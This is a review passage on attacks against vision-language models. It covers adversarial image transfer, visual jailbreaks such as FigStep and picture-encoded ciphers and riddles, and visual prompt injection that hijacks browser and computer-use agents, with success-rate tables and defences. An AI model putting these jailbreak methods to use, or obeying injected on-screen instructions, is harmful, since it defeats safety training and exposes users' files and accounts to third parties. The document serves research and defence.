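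Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image may leave the optimiser too much freedom. There were about 10 to the power of 1.9 million possible images in their attacks, compared with roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possible text strings in the attacks that had transferred between language models. The optimiser can therefore find an image that exploits only quirks of the attacked models. This would explain why eight models were no harder to break than one. It can't be the full explanation, because attacks on image classifiers also alter many pixels, and those attacks do transfer.

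### Two networks that agree on everything except the attack

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They distinguish attacks in data space, which change the input that all models share, from attacks in representation space, which change the vectors inside one model. They claim that data-space attacks can transfer between models, but that representation-space attacks usually can't unless the models' internal vectors happen to be aligned.

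A short proof shows the difference. Suppose a network turns an input x into a vector φ(x) of H numbers and then computes its output with a list of weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network stores the same vector in rotated form, as Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is a rotation. It uses the weights Qᵀw, so the rotations cancel:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The two networks give the same output for every input. If an attacker changes the input from x to x + δ, both outputs become w · φ(x + δ), so the attack transfers perfectly.

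Now suppose the attacker adds a vector d to the internal representation instead. The first network's output changes by w · d, and the second's by w · (Qd). For a given length, the most damaging d points in the same direction as w. The share of the damage that carries over to the second network is then

R = w · (Qw) / |w|² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy. With two dimensions and a quarter turn, θ is 90° and nothing carries over. The first network reads its answer from the horizontal axis and the second from the vertical one, so a horizontal push affects only the first.

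With a random rotation, Qw points in a random direction, and R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1, so R² averages 1/H. The average size of R, ignoring its sign, is close to

√(2 / (πH))

Many language models with about 7 billion parameters use vectors of 4,096 numbers. For H = 4,096, the formula gives √(2 / 12,868) ≈ 0.012, so on average about 1.2% of the effect carries over. This figure overstates the danger, because R is negative half the time, and the change then pushes the second network away from what the attacker wants. The chance that R is above 10% or below −10% is less than three in a billion.

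Applying this to images takes a further step, because every VLM receives the same pixels as input. Gupta and colleagues argue that for a VLM with a connector, the shared data is really the text. An image reaches the language model only as vectors from a connector that each developer trained separately, so it works more like a change to the model's internals. This is an analogy that the proof doesn't cover. Two VLMs that responded identically to every picture would also fail on the same altered pictures. The explanation therefore also assumes that VLMs agree about ordinary photographs but disagree about strange ones, which is plausible but an extra assumption.

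Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Pictures altered to fool one classifier fooled the others nearly as well, but changes made to one classifier's internal layers mostly didn't work on the others. Similarly, input vectors optimised on one language model rarely affected an independently trained one, but they did transfer among 13 versions of a single Llama model with slightly different further training. The internal vectors of those versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

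Image attacks seem to fail to transfer between VLMs because of the connector. Gupta and colleagues found that no two of the VLMs they compared had similar vectors right after it. When they optimised those vectors directly against the language model, instead of optimising the pixels, the attack transferred. A problem at the connector is also consistent with the failure on the model with a separate connector stage. Text attacks also transferred within the same family of VLMs, with success rates from 0 to 100% depending on the target.

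Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, and their attacks on language models gave quite different results from one run to the next. They tested only VLMs with connectors. But Javier Rando and colleagues had found the same lack of transfer between versions of Chameleon, which has no such connector, so separately trained connectors can't be the only cause.

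### Wrong descriptions transfer much better

An attack that aims only to make a model misdescribe a picture is far easier to transfer to another model. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used only open CLIP-type models to alter 100 pictures so that each would pass for some other picture, then asked commercial models to describe the altered pictures. A lenient judge counted an attack as successful if the description was somewhat similar to that of the other picture. A stricter test used keywords such as "kid", "eating" and "cake".

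| Model | Lenient judge | At least half the keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 18% | 3% |

The 95% figure therefore means that GPT-4o nearly always reported something like the intended content, but seldom all of it. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, did no better than GPT-4o. That makes sense if the error occurs when the model processes the image, because its reasoning then starts from a wrong description. The attack also depends on visible changes to the image. When the changes were a quarter as large, success by the lenient measure fell to 26% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

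The open models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, an imitation of Flamingo, use the same CLIP encoder with different language models. Schlarmann and colleagues found that pictures altered to spoil OpenFlamingo's captions also cut LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 25.5. Schaeffer and colleagues found no such transfer for jailbreaks, even between image-and-text models with the same encoder.

The difference probably lies in what the attack has to change. Encoders trained on captions have all learned roughly the same categories, so if several of them classify an image as a cake, others are likely to do so too. The visual tokens that make a language model stop refusing vary more between models.

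*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports considerably better transfer for jailbreaks too, so the earlier failures don't guarantee that closed models are safe from these attacks. Schaeffer and colleagues had said they weren't claiming that such attacks don't exist.

### Adversarially trained encoders

The main defence is adversarial training. For each training image, the software searches for the small change that most disrupts the network's output, then adjusts the weights to reduce that disruption. TeCoA did this for CLIP, using ImageNet's labels to train the encoder to classify altered images correctly. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes the drawback as overfitting. The encoder becomes robust for ImageNet's categories, but its embeddings of other things can shift. TeCoA classifies by cosine similarity,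 which ignores a vector's length, so it also does nothing to preserve the embedding lengths that LLaVA's connector depends on.

Schlarmann and colleagues' method, FARE, needs no labels or captions. It compares the new encoder φ with the original CLIP encoder φ₀ and minimises

L(x) = max |φ(z) − φ₀(x)|² over all images z close to x

The new encoder is trained to give every slightly altered version of a picture nearly the same embedding that CLIP gave the original. If the loss were zero, the new encoder would match CLIP exactly on ordinary pictures, and small changes would not affect its output. Developers can therefore put it into an existing VLM without retraining anything else. Training it took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

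In this table, "weak" and "strong" refer to how large the changes were during adversarial training. For the middle two columns, no colour value changed by more than 4 levels out of 255. For the last column, values could change by up to 64 levels.

| Encoder | Ordinary accuracy, 13 datasets | Accuracy under attack | LLaVA writes the attacker's exact sentence | Harmful requests LLaVA fulfils, of 40 |
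|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 36 |
| TeCoA, strong | 54.2% | 31.9% | 0% | 23 |
| FARE, weak | 67.0% | 20.5% | 2.0% | |
| FARE, strong | 61.1% | 32.4% | 0% | 23 |

The robust encoder greatly improves protection against hidden messages. With the strong FARE encoder, LLaVA correctly identified the train in the altered photograph. Jailbreaks are harder to prevent, partly because the attacker can change the picture more. LLaVA fulfilled 12 or 13 of the 40 requests with an ordinary image. Compared with that baseline, the robust encoder removed much, but not all, of the attack's effect. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and say it may overestimate the protection.

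The 12-point drop in accuracy is an average, and some losses were much larger. On satellite images, the strong FARE encoder's accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. LLaVA's score on questions about text in photographs fell from 37.1% to 27.6%, and it more often described objects that weren't there. An encoder that ignores small differences between pictures will also miss some that matter, such as the strokes that distinguish two letters.

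Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested these encoders with stronger attacks and changes of up to 8 levels, twice the limit used in FARE's training. They compared these encoders with one adversarially trained on a huge collection of image-text pairs. The caption scores measure agreement with human-written captions.

| LLaVA-1.5 with | Captions, ordinary | Captions, attacked | Questions, ordinary | Questions, attacked |
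|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE, strong | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Large-scale robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of the rest of the VLM | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

FARE gave only modest protection here, and attacks that force an exact sentence mostly worked again. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that FARE's embeddings stay close to CLIP's originals, which is also what makes FARE convenient. Their preferred encoder has no such restriction, so it loses less performance on ordinary images and resists attacks better, but they had to train LLaVA to work with it. It also reduced toxic output under image jailbreaks, although they had not trained it for that. Even so, an attack cut the best version's caption score by about half.

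Starting from a robust encoder was essential. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to a LLaVA model with the ordinary CLIP encoder, its caption score on unaltered pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under the strongest attack still dropped to zero. The language model apparently can't learn to interpret visual tokens that an attacker can change almost arbitrarily. Even a robust encoder is unlikely to help against a harmful request in a picture's visible content, because its training preserves what the picture shows.

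A defence that needs less computation is to disturb the picture before the model sees it. Optimised changes are fragile, so random noise can spoil them while barely affecting an ordinary photograph. In Malik and colleagues' tests, noise raised the cosine similarity between the features of altered and original pictures from 0.53 to 0.71, and LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder recovered to about the level of the robust models. Qi and colleagues got a similar result by adding noise and then using an image generator to clean up the picture. The share of toxic outputs from MiniGPT-4 fell from 67.2% to between 29.9% and 39.3%, around the 34.8% it produced with no attack. Malik and colleagues' defence held up when the attacker prepared for the noise, but not when the attacker had full access to the system and could adapt to the defence.

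## Visual jailbreaks: harmful requests conveyed by pictures

A visual jailbreak is an image that a user gives a VLM to make it comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. The simplest kind conveys the request through words, objects or scenes that a person could also recognise, and needs no optimised pixels.

Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023), in *FigStep*, define a jailbreak by its effect:

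P(useful answer | altered request) > P(useful answer | plain request)

The plain request is the forbidden question, typed. If a model answers the typed question just as often, the picture has achieved nothing.

A VLM may comply with a pictured request that it would refuse in typed form, because it can understand the picture but its developers taught it to refuse mostly with typed examples. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that can't make out the picture, or to one whose developers also trained it to refuse harmful requests in pictures. Even a model trained only on typed refusals might recognise a harmful meaning in any form.

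### Screenshots of known jailbreaks

Before releasing GPT-4V in 2023, OpenAI turned a large collection of known text jailbreaks into screenshots, which tested whether images offered a new way to deliver them. The launch version refused more forbidden requests than earlier versions, which OpenAI attributes to extra safety training and to filters outside the model. The launch version and its filters together refused 100% of the screenshots of requests that the model should refuse. This met OpenAI's internal target but doesn't show how the model would have done without the filters.

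One of the filters reads any text in an uploaded image and gives it a moderation score, as if the user had typed it. This can catch a photographed sentence but not a request conveyed without words. OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse such requests using "image synonyms", pictures that stand in for words, such as a knife for "kill". GPT-4 picked the two most harmful short phrases in each typed example, OpenAI replaced them with pictures from the web, and people removed the examples that no longer made sense. After this training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. OpenAI also used image synonyms in its tests, so the figure may not hold for pictures that convey a request in some other way.

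GPT-4V was less consistent with hate symbols. It usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but it sometimes wrote songs or poems praising a group when the user showed it in a picture without naming it. It also identified the historical meaning of the Templar Cross but missed that American hate groups have adopted it. A model can therefore interpret a picture well enough to follow a request without detecting that the request is harmful.

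Outside tests also found GPT-4V harder to jailbreak than the open models of the time. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, put 1,445 harmful questions to 11 language models and VLMs. They also found that visual jailbreaks transferred less well between models than textual ones.

### FigStep and MM-SafetyBench

FigStep turns a harmful question into a picture of text and adds an innocuous typed instruction. Gong and colleagues tested it on six open VLMs with 500 questions. They read all 66,000 replies from their experiments themselves and counted an attack as successful if any of five tries produced a forbidden answer.

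| Model | Typed question | FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 57.4% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 45.4% | 88.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 with LLaMA-2-Chat | 23.8% | 82.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna, 7 billion | 50.6% | 68.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna, 13 billion | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| CogVLM | 8.2% | 87.0% |
| Average | 44.8% | 82.5% |

The average gain of 38 points somewhat overstates the loss of refusals. CogVLM rarely refused the typed questions. It mostly failed to understand them, and often replied that the image contained no such information even though there was no image. Without CogVLM, the average rises from 52.1% to 81.6%, or about 30 points.

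MiniGPT-4 with LLaMA-2-Chat gives clearer evidence, because LLaMA-2-Chat had thorough safety training. On the seven most plainly harmful topics, the attack's success rate rose from 5.1% with typed requests to 76.9% with pictures. The other three topics were requests for expert advice, and the model already answered 67.3% of those when they were typed.

The picture wasn't the only thing that changed, since FigStep also rephrases the request. Gong and colleagues separated the two effects on a sample of 50 questions:

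| Form of the request | LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | MiniGPT-4 with LLaMA-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question, typed | 32% | 18% |
| Plain question, as a picture | 0% | 26% |
| FigStep's wording, typed | 60% | 30% |
| FigStep's wording, as a picture | 92% | 90% |

The wording accounts for nearly half of LLaVA's rise from 32% to 92%. A picture of the plain question made LLaVA less likely to help, so putting words into an image isn't enough by itself.

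Gong and colleagues also looked at the vectors in the last layer of each model. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, typed harmful questions formed a separate group from typed harmless ones, but the two groups overlapped when the questions were presented as FigStep pictures. This fits the idea that the models could read the pictures without detecting the harm. The evidence is weak, though, because a two-dimensional plot of such vectors can hide a separation that exists in the full space.

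*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) pairs 1,680 questions with three pictures each. One picture shows a generated scene related to the question, one shows the key phrase in writing, and one combines the two. LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters gave unsafe answers to 41% of the typed questions on average, 45% with the scene, and 72% with either the written phrase or the combined picture.

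These averages include political questions and ordinary questions about law, money and health, and LLaVA answered 79% to 95% of those when they were typed. The effect is larger in the other eight of the 13 scenarios, such as fraud and malware, where the average is 11% for typed questions, 16% with the scene and 56% with the combination. In these scenarios, written words raised the average far more than depicted objects did.

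Liu and colleagues proposed that a picture related to the question makes the model rely on its connector and visual training, which included no safety examples, while with an unrelated picture the language model still refuses as it was trained to. In a preliminary test, LLaVA-1.5 complied with only 5.1% of requests about illegal activities when the picture was unrelated. They also found that their pictures succeeded much less often when a prompt told the model to reject malicious questions.

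In a 2026 study, Azulay and colleagues tried both methods on newer models with a different set of harmful requests. The table shows how often the methods succeeded within five tries.

| Model | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench, scene and words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.1% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 49.1% | 44.6% |
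| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 11.3% | 60.8% |

Most of these rates are far below those of 2023, but the improvement is uneven. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than the smaller Qwen3-VL on FigStep and much better on the other method. A low score on one old attack is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on a similar one.

### How visual training weakens refusals

Part of the weakness in open VLMs appears even when a request contains no image. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) gave the same text-only requests to several VLMs and to the language models inside them. Vicuna-7B failed to refuse 9.5% of one set of unsafe questions, while the LLaVA-1.5 model built on it failed to refuse 26.5%. On another set, LLaMA-2-Chat refused everything, while MiniGPT-v2, a VLM based on it, failed to refuse 19.0%.

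These models had become more compliant in general. LLaVA also answered 91.2% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "shoot" a photo, compared with 74.0% for Vicuna. Visual training rewards the model for answering nearly everything, so it probably weakens refusals of every kind.

An automatic classifier flagged 247 of LLaVA's training examples as unsafe. When Zong and colleagues removed these and retrained the model, its failure rate on the unsafe questions fell only from 26.5% to 22.5%. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from ordinary examples, though the classifier may have missed some harmful ones.

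VLGuard, a dataset built to restore refusals, contains 2,000 images with about 3,000 instructions and answers. Each harmless image comes with both a safe and an unsafe instruction, so a model can't learn to refuse just by recognising the picture. One version of LLaVA-1.5 was trained on VLGuard and another on text-only safety data. Both were also trained on the same 5,000 ordinary examples. The table shows how often the model failed to refuse.

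| Safety data | Typed harmful request | Harmless image, harmful request | Harmful image | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 87.5% | 72.6% | 90.4% |
| Text only | 0% | 85.1% | 56.6% | 87.0% |
| VLGuard | 0% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

This is the most direct test of whether refusals learned from text extend to images, because it varies the safety data and keeps the starting model the same. LLaVA's refusals mostly did not extend. As the second column shows, safety training on text failed even when the harmful request was typed and the accompanying image was harmless.

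The near-perfect results for VLGuard are partly due to the test images coming from the same collections as the training images. But the model also refused all of FigStep's pictures, which weren't in the training data. A model trained without the privacy examples still refused harmful images about privacy. The improvement thus extended somewhat beyond the training examples, although white-box attacks could still make the models more harmful.

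Safety training with images can also make a model refuse too much. After training on VLGuard alone, LLaVA answered only 41.6% of the harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Adding the 5,000 ordinary examples raised this to 80.8%, still below the original 91.2%. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that training on VLGuard made a newer model, InternVL2 with 8 billion parameters, overly defensive and noticeably less helpful. LLaVA stayed helpful, which the paper attributes to the added ordinary examples coming from LLaVA's own training data.

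### Typed and pictured versions of the same attack

LLaVA had no safety training with images, so its results may not apply to commercial models. In a more current comparison, Azulay and colleagues gave six models matching typed and pictured versions of several attacks. Some attacks were ciphers that encode a request, and others were riddles that only imply the forbidden idea. In replacement attacks, a harmless object or word stands in for a harmful one, and the context shows what is missing. The table counts an attack as successful if it worked within five tries or, for riddles, with any of several combinations.

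| Model | Cipher: typed / pictured | Riddle: typed / pictured | Replacement: typed / object in picture / word in picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% / 40.9% | 39.6% / 13.8% | 8.1% / 4.1% / 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% / 97.5% | 67.9% / 52.2% | 58.8% / 52.0% / 32.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% / 14.5% | – / 6.3% | 19.0% / 45.6% / 48.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% / 8.2% | 24.5% / 13.2% | 16.9% / 11.5% / 14.4% |
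| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion | 86.8% / 86.2% | 51.6% / 29.6% | 29.5% / 35.6% / 51.5% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 84.9% / 87.4% | 62.3% / 38.4% | 39.0% / 41.1% / 58.1% |

The pictured version worked better in 11 of the 23 comparisons and the typed version in 12. The better format varied even within one model. Pictures made Claude Haiku 4.5 about four times as likely to comply when the request was in a cipher, but about a third as likely when it was in a riddle. GPT-5.2 resisted both ciphers well. Its percentages are consistent with a set of 159 requests, in which case the difference between 5.7% and 8.2% is only four requests.

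The riddles were probably less effective as pictures because the models had trouble solving them. Azulay and colleagues' judges recorded misunderstandings separately from refusals, and found more misunderstandings with the pictured riddles than with the typed ones. A model that can't solve a riddle avoids giving a harmful answer without having recognised any harm. Azulay and colleagues warn that such attacks could become more effective as models get better at visual reasoning.

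They also looked inside Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters to see what happens when an object is replaced. They read off the words that each layer would predict. In the later layers, the harmful object's name was likely even though the picture didn't show that object, and the visible object's name became likely again only at the end. The internal signal associated with refusal was much weaker than for pictures that showed the harmful object openly. The model had apparently inferred the harmful meaning without triggering a refusal, as one would expect from the argument for visual jailbreaks. They call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from one small model.

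*Reading Between the Pixels*, another 2026 study, found that typed text can be a stronger attack than pictures of the same text. It compared the two using 1,000 harmful prompts, most of which already contained a jailbreak in words. The developers' filters were off for the commercial models, so filters on typed input can't explain the results.

| Model | Typed | As a picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
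| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 48.9% | 48.2% |

The right-hand column shows the best result from twelve text sizes, so the comparison favours the pictures. One reason for GPT-4o's large drop is that 23% of the prompts contained strings that a computer had optimised token by token. These prompts accounted for about half of the successful typed attacks on GPT-4o, and their success rate fell from 76.4% when typed to 4.9% as pictures, probably because an image doesn't give the model the same exact tokens. But GPT-4o and Claude also complied less often with every other kind of prompt in the study when it was shown as a picture, possibly because their safety training included pictures of harmful text, though the study didn't test this.

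The same study supports the premise that the model has to understand the picture for the attack to work. Attacks succeeded far less often when the text was too small or blurred to read. Across text sizes, they succeeded more often when the picture's embedding was closer to that of its typed text, with correlations of −0.71 to −0.93 between distance and success in two separate embedding models. Distance and success probably both depend on how legible the text is, so the correlations don't show that closeness in an embedding space causes compliance.

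### Which property of the picture matters

A picture used in a jailbreak may differ from an ordinary one in several ways at once. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, tried to separate these differences using 313 harmful requests and five VLMs. They first checked that the picture mattered. GPT-4o complied with 1.3% of the requests when they were typed without a picture, 0% when a harmless, unrelated picture accompanied them, and 28.4% when the picture was designed as an attack. Adding an image therefore didn't by itself weaken GPT-4o's refusals, though it did weaken those of LLaVA after safety training on text.

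They then varied one property at a time where they could:

- **Visual clutter.** Some researchers had proposed that a busy picture distracts the model from the harm. When Chen and colleagues raised the number of different regions in a composite picture from one to nine, success on Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters stayed at about 46%. On Qwen3-VL with 8 billion it rose by 3.5 points, which could be chance. They didn't manage to isolate the number of tiles, so clutter might still matter in that form.
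- **Density of detail.** Two standard measures, pixel entropy and the size of the compressed file, didn't reliably distinguish parts of attack pictures from ordinary photographs. A filter based on them would miss attacks or block harmless pictures.
- **Relation to the request.** Chen and colleagues took generated scenes that matched each request and swapped them between requests, so that the collection of pictures stayed the same but no longer fitted the text. Success on Qwen3-VL fell by 11.9 points. The other four models showed no significant effect.

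The last result gives some support to Liu and colleagues' idea that related pictures weaken refusals, but only for one model. The swap may also have changed more than relevance, because an unrelated harmful scene could make a model more cautious. Chen and colleagues didn't test unrelated harmless scenes, which would have checked for this.

Two versions of a composite picture with unplanned differences in padding and borders had success rates of 60% and 41% on Gemma 3, a larger gap than the 12 points from deliberately swapping the scenes. Using a different judge also changed scores by up to 18 points. This affects the scene-swapping result less because the same judge scored both sets of replies, but 12 points is still close to the usual disagreement between judges.

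The models also differed greatly in which attacks they resisted. FigStep, which shows the request as plainly written text in a picture, succeeded on 0% of requests with GPT-4o and 1% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but on 73% with the open model GLM-4.1V-Thinking. Another method, which disguises the written words, succeeded on 81% with GPT-4o and 2% with Claude. Composite pictures succeeded on 28% with GPT-4o and 32% with Claude. These results suggest that GPT-4o's refusals cover some kinds of picture much better than others.

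### What a cross-modality gap can mean

Azulay and colleagues use the term "cross-modality alignment gap" for the failure of text-based safety training to extend to pictures. Zong and colleagues' experiment with LLaVA is good evidence of such a gap, but it doesn't show that VLMs are generally easier to jailbreak with pictures than with words. In matched attacks, pictures worked better than words about as often as the reverse, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were safer with pictures of text than with typed text.

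*Reading Between the Pixels* measures the gap as the success rate with images minus the success rate with text. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a gap of +30 points for ciphers and −26 for riddles. The gap depends on both the model and the attack, so no single figure can represent it for a model.

Success rates also mix refusal with understanding. If a model can't give harmful help with a request it hasn't understood, then

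P(complies) = P(understands) × P(complies, given that it understands)

A hypothetical model might understand 95% of typed requests and comply with 20% of those, or 19% overall. If it understands only 50% of the pictured versions and complies with 30% of those, its overall rate is 15%. The model looks safer on pictures, although it complies with a larger share of the pictured requests it understands. The riddles may well be such a case, so a fairer comparison for them would count only the replies in which the model worked out the forbidden idea.

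An average over many requests can also hide how obvious the harm was in each one. The benchmark in *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels each case by severity and by how well the text and the image each conceal the intent. The paper also compares models' written reasoning with their final answers.

The evidence so far suggests that visual jailbreaks are most likely to work when the model can easily interpret the picture and its safety training didn't include similar ones. As vision improves, models can interpret more pictures, but safety training with images is also covering more of them.

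### Filters on the answer

An input filter has to recognise a harmful request in any form, including ciphers and scenes that contain no forbidden word. Filtering the output is easier in one respect, because the model usually answers in ordinary text. An output classifier is a separate model that estimates whether the answer is harmful. OpenAI already applied its text moderation to GPT-4V's outputs as well as to typed inputs.

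Azulay and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard-Stream, an output classifier with 0.6 billion parameters, on replies to their pictured cipher. It flagged most of the harmful answers and rarely flagged refusals. This is encouraging for such a small model, but refusals are easy to recognise as safe. A classifier in real use must also let through detailed answers to legitimate questions about chemistry, medicine or computer security.

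False alarms matter because harmful answers are rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million answers, it would flag 90 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. A developer could send flagged answers to a slower, more accurate check instead of blocking them all. An attacker may also try to evade the classifier by asking for the answer in code or in harmless-looking pieces. The test on the pictured cipher didn't include these tactics.

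### Image tests of newer OpenAI models

The *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations* page on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark scores, gives second-hand results for several OpenAI models. Higher scores indicate greater safety.

| Kind of content | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit content | 94.6 | 97.2 | 98.8 |
| Attack planning | 95.6 | 98 | 100 |
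| Extremism | 96.4 | 96.2 | 98 |
| Hate | 98.9 | 93.5 | 96.8 |

GPT-5 scored higher than o3 in all four categories, but GPT-4o still scored highest on hate. The categories are based on content, so the scores don't show whether a model resists particular kinds of attack, such as ciphers or disguised writing.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI tested the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and new automated attacks. It also trained the model to refuse more readily for users flagged as potentially high-risk. The overview doesn't report results for images separately, so the improvement could be smaller for pictured requests than for typed ones.

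## Visual prompt injection against agents

In visual prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim, unlike in a visual jailbreak. OpenAI's *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection* explains that the attacker targets the agent instead of tricking a person or exploiting a flaw in the browser software.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives limited protection, because the attacker often asks for something the agent should do when its user asks, such as signing in, sending an email or downloading a file. The attacker also doesn't need to pick a particular victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which can compromise every agent that summarises it.

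### From screenshot to click

An agent that works from screenshots repeats the same few steps until the task is done. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, describe them roughly like this:

1. The software takes a screenshot. For some agents it also lists the page's buttons, links and fields, each with a number.
2. The VLM receives the user's task and the screenshot, and writes what to do next.
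3. The software extracts a command from that text, such as a click on element 21, and discards the rest.
4. The browser carries out the command, the page changes, and the software takes a new screenshot.

Computer-use agents usually work from the screenshot alone and give the coordinates of each click. Many of them can also open files and run programs. Browser-use agents stay inside the browser and often receive information from the page's code as well.

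When an agent works from screenshots, an attacker can inject instructions by placing text on the screen. In a text-only system, developers can at least mark where a web page begins and ends, and train the model to distrust commands between the marks. They can mark a screenshot only as a whole, and within it a website's buttons, an advertisement, a stranger's email and an operating system warning all reach the model as the same kind of visual token. Frames and logos hint at who wrote what, but an attacker can draw those too. The agent can't ignore all on-screen instructions either, because most tasks require it to follow prompts such as "enter your postcode".

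### Notices, road signs and notes

An agent can't decide whether to obey a sentence just by checking whether it is phrased as a command. Suppose a shopping site logs the user out and shows a login notice. If the user lets the agent sign in, following the notice is part of the task. But an attacker can copy the notice exactly and change only the address the button links to. The screenshot doesn't show that address, so the agent can't use it to tell the two notices apart. A program that reads the page's code could check the address, or the agent could leave signing in to the user.

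A road sign is also an instruction from a third party, and it may force a delivery robot off its planned route. The robot's owner presumably wants it to obey traffic rules, so a no-entry sign is an attack if it is fake but not if it is genuine, even when the two look identical.

An image can contain commands from the user. If someone photographs a handwritten to-do list and asks the agent to work through it, the agent should do what the list says. But if a colleague has secretly added a line to the list, the photograph contains both the user's commands and an injection.

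The important factors in all these cases are who wrote the text and whether the user would want that person to direct the agent. A defence that examines only the image cannot check either directly.

### VPI-Bench

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) has 306 test cases built on copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The user gives the agent a harmless task, such as finding the cheapest glasses. The agent then encounters a pop-up, message or email containing instructions to do something else, such as uploading a private file. A person would usually spot the attack, but the researchers assume nobody is watching.

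Three language models judged by majority vote whether the agent had completed the attacker's task in each run. Their verdicts matched human labels 95% of the time. The table shows how often agents completed the task.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer use | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer use | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
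| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser use | 100% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o, browser use | 87.7% | 84.2% | 49.1% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5, browser use | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

The highest rates were 51% for computer use and 100% for browser use. The 51% is based on few examples, because only about 23 of the 306 cases use Messenger, and the two kinds of agent share them. Browser-use agents could also find the injected text in the page's code, so the 100% isn't a purely visual result.

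Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's built-in defences for the lower rates in computer use. The defences may be part of the reason, but the two kinds of agent also faced different malicious tasks, and on Messenger, Sonnet 3.7 did worse in computer use than in browser use.

Attacks worked better when they resembled the user's request. An agent that is already writing messages, for example, has a plausible reason to send another. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task 96.7% of the time when the user wanted replies to emails, but only 16.7% when the user wanted a summary.

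### AgentHijack and the steps after the model's output

An injected command that a model accepts does no harm unless the software also recognises it and carries it out. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured these stages separately in 600 runs with five open models. They used a patch of optimised pixels instead of readable words. The patch was meant to make an agent working on a harmless task run a terminal command, such as one that copies a private key.

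| Stage | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output contains the attacker's command | 507 | 84.5% | |
| The software recognises it as an action | 282 | 47.0% | 55.6% |
| Files, settings or services change as the attacker wanted | 122 | 20.3% | 43.3% |

Some models surrounded the command with explanations or garbled it. Others typed it in the wrong place or returned to the user's task. Some patches were also weaker on live pages, which looked slightly different from the screenshots used to optimise the patches.

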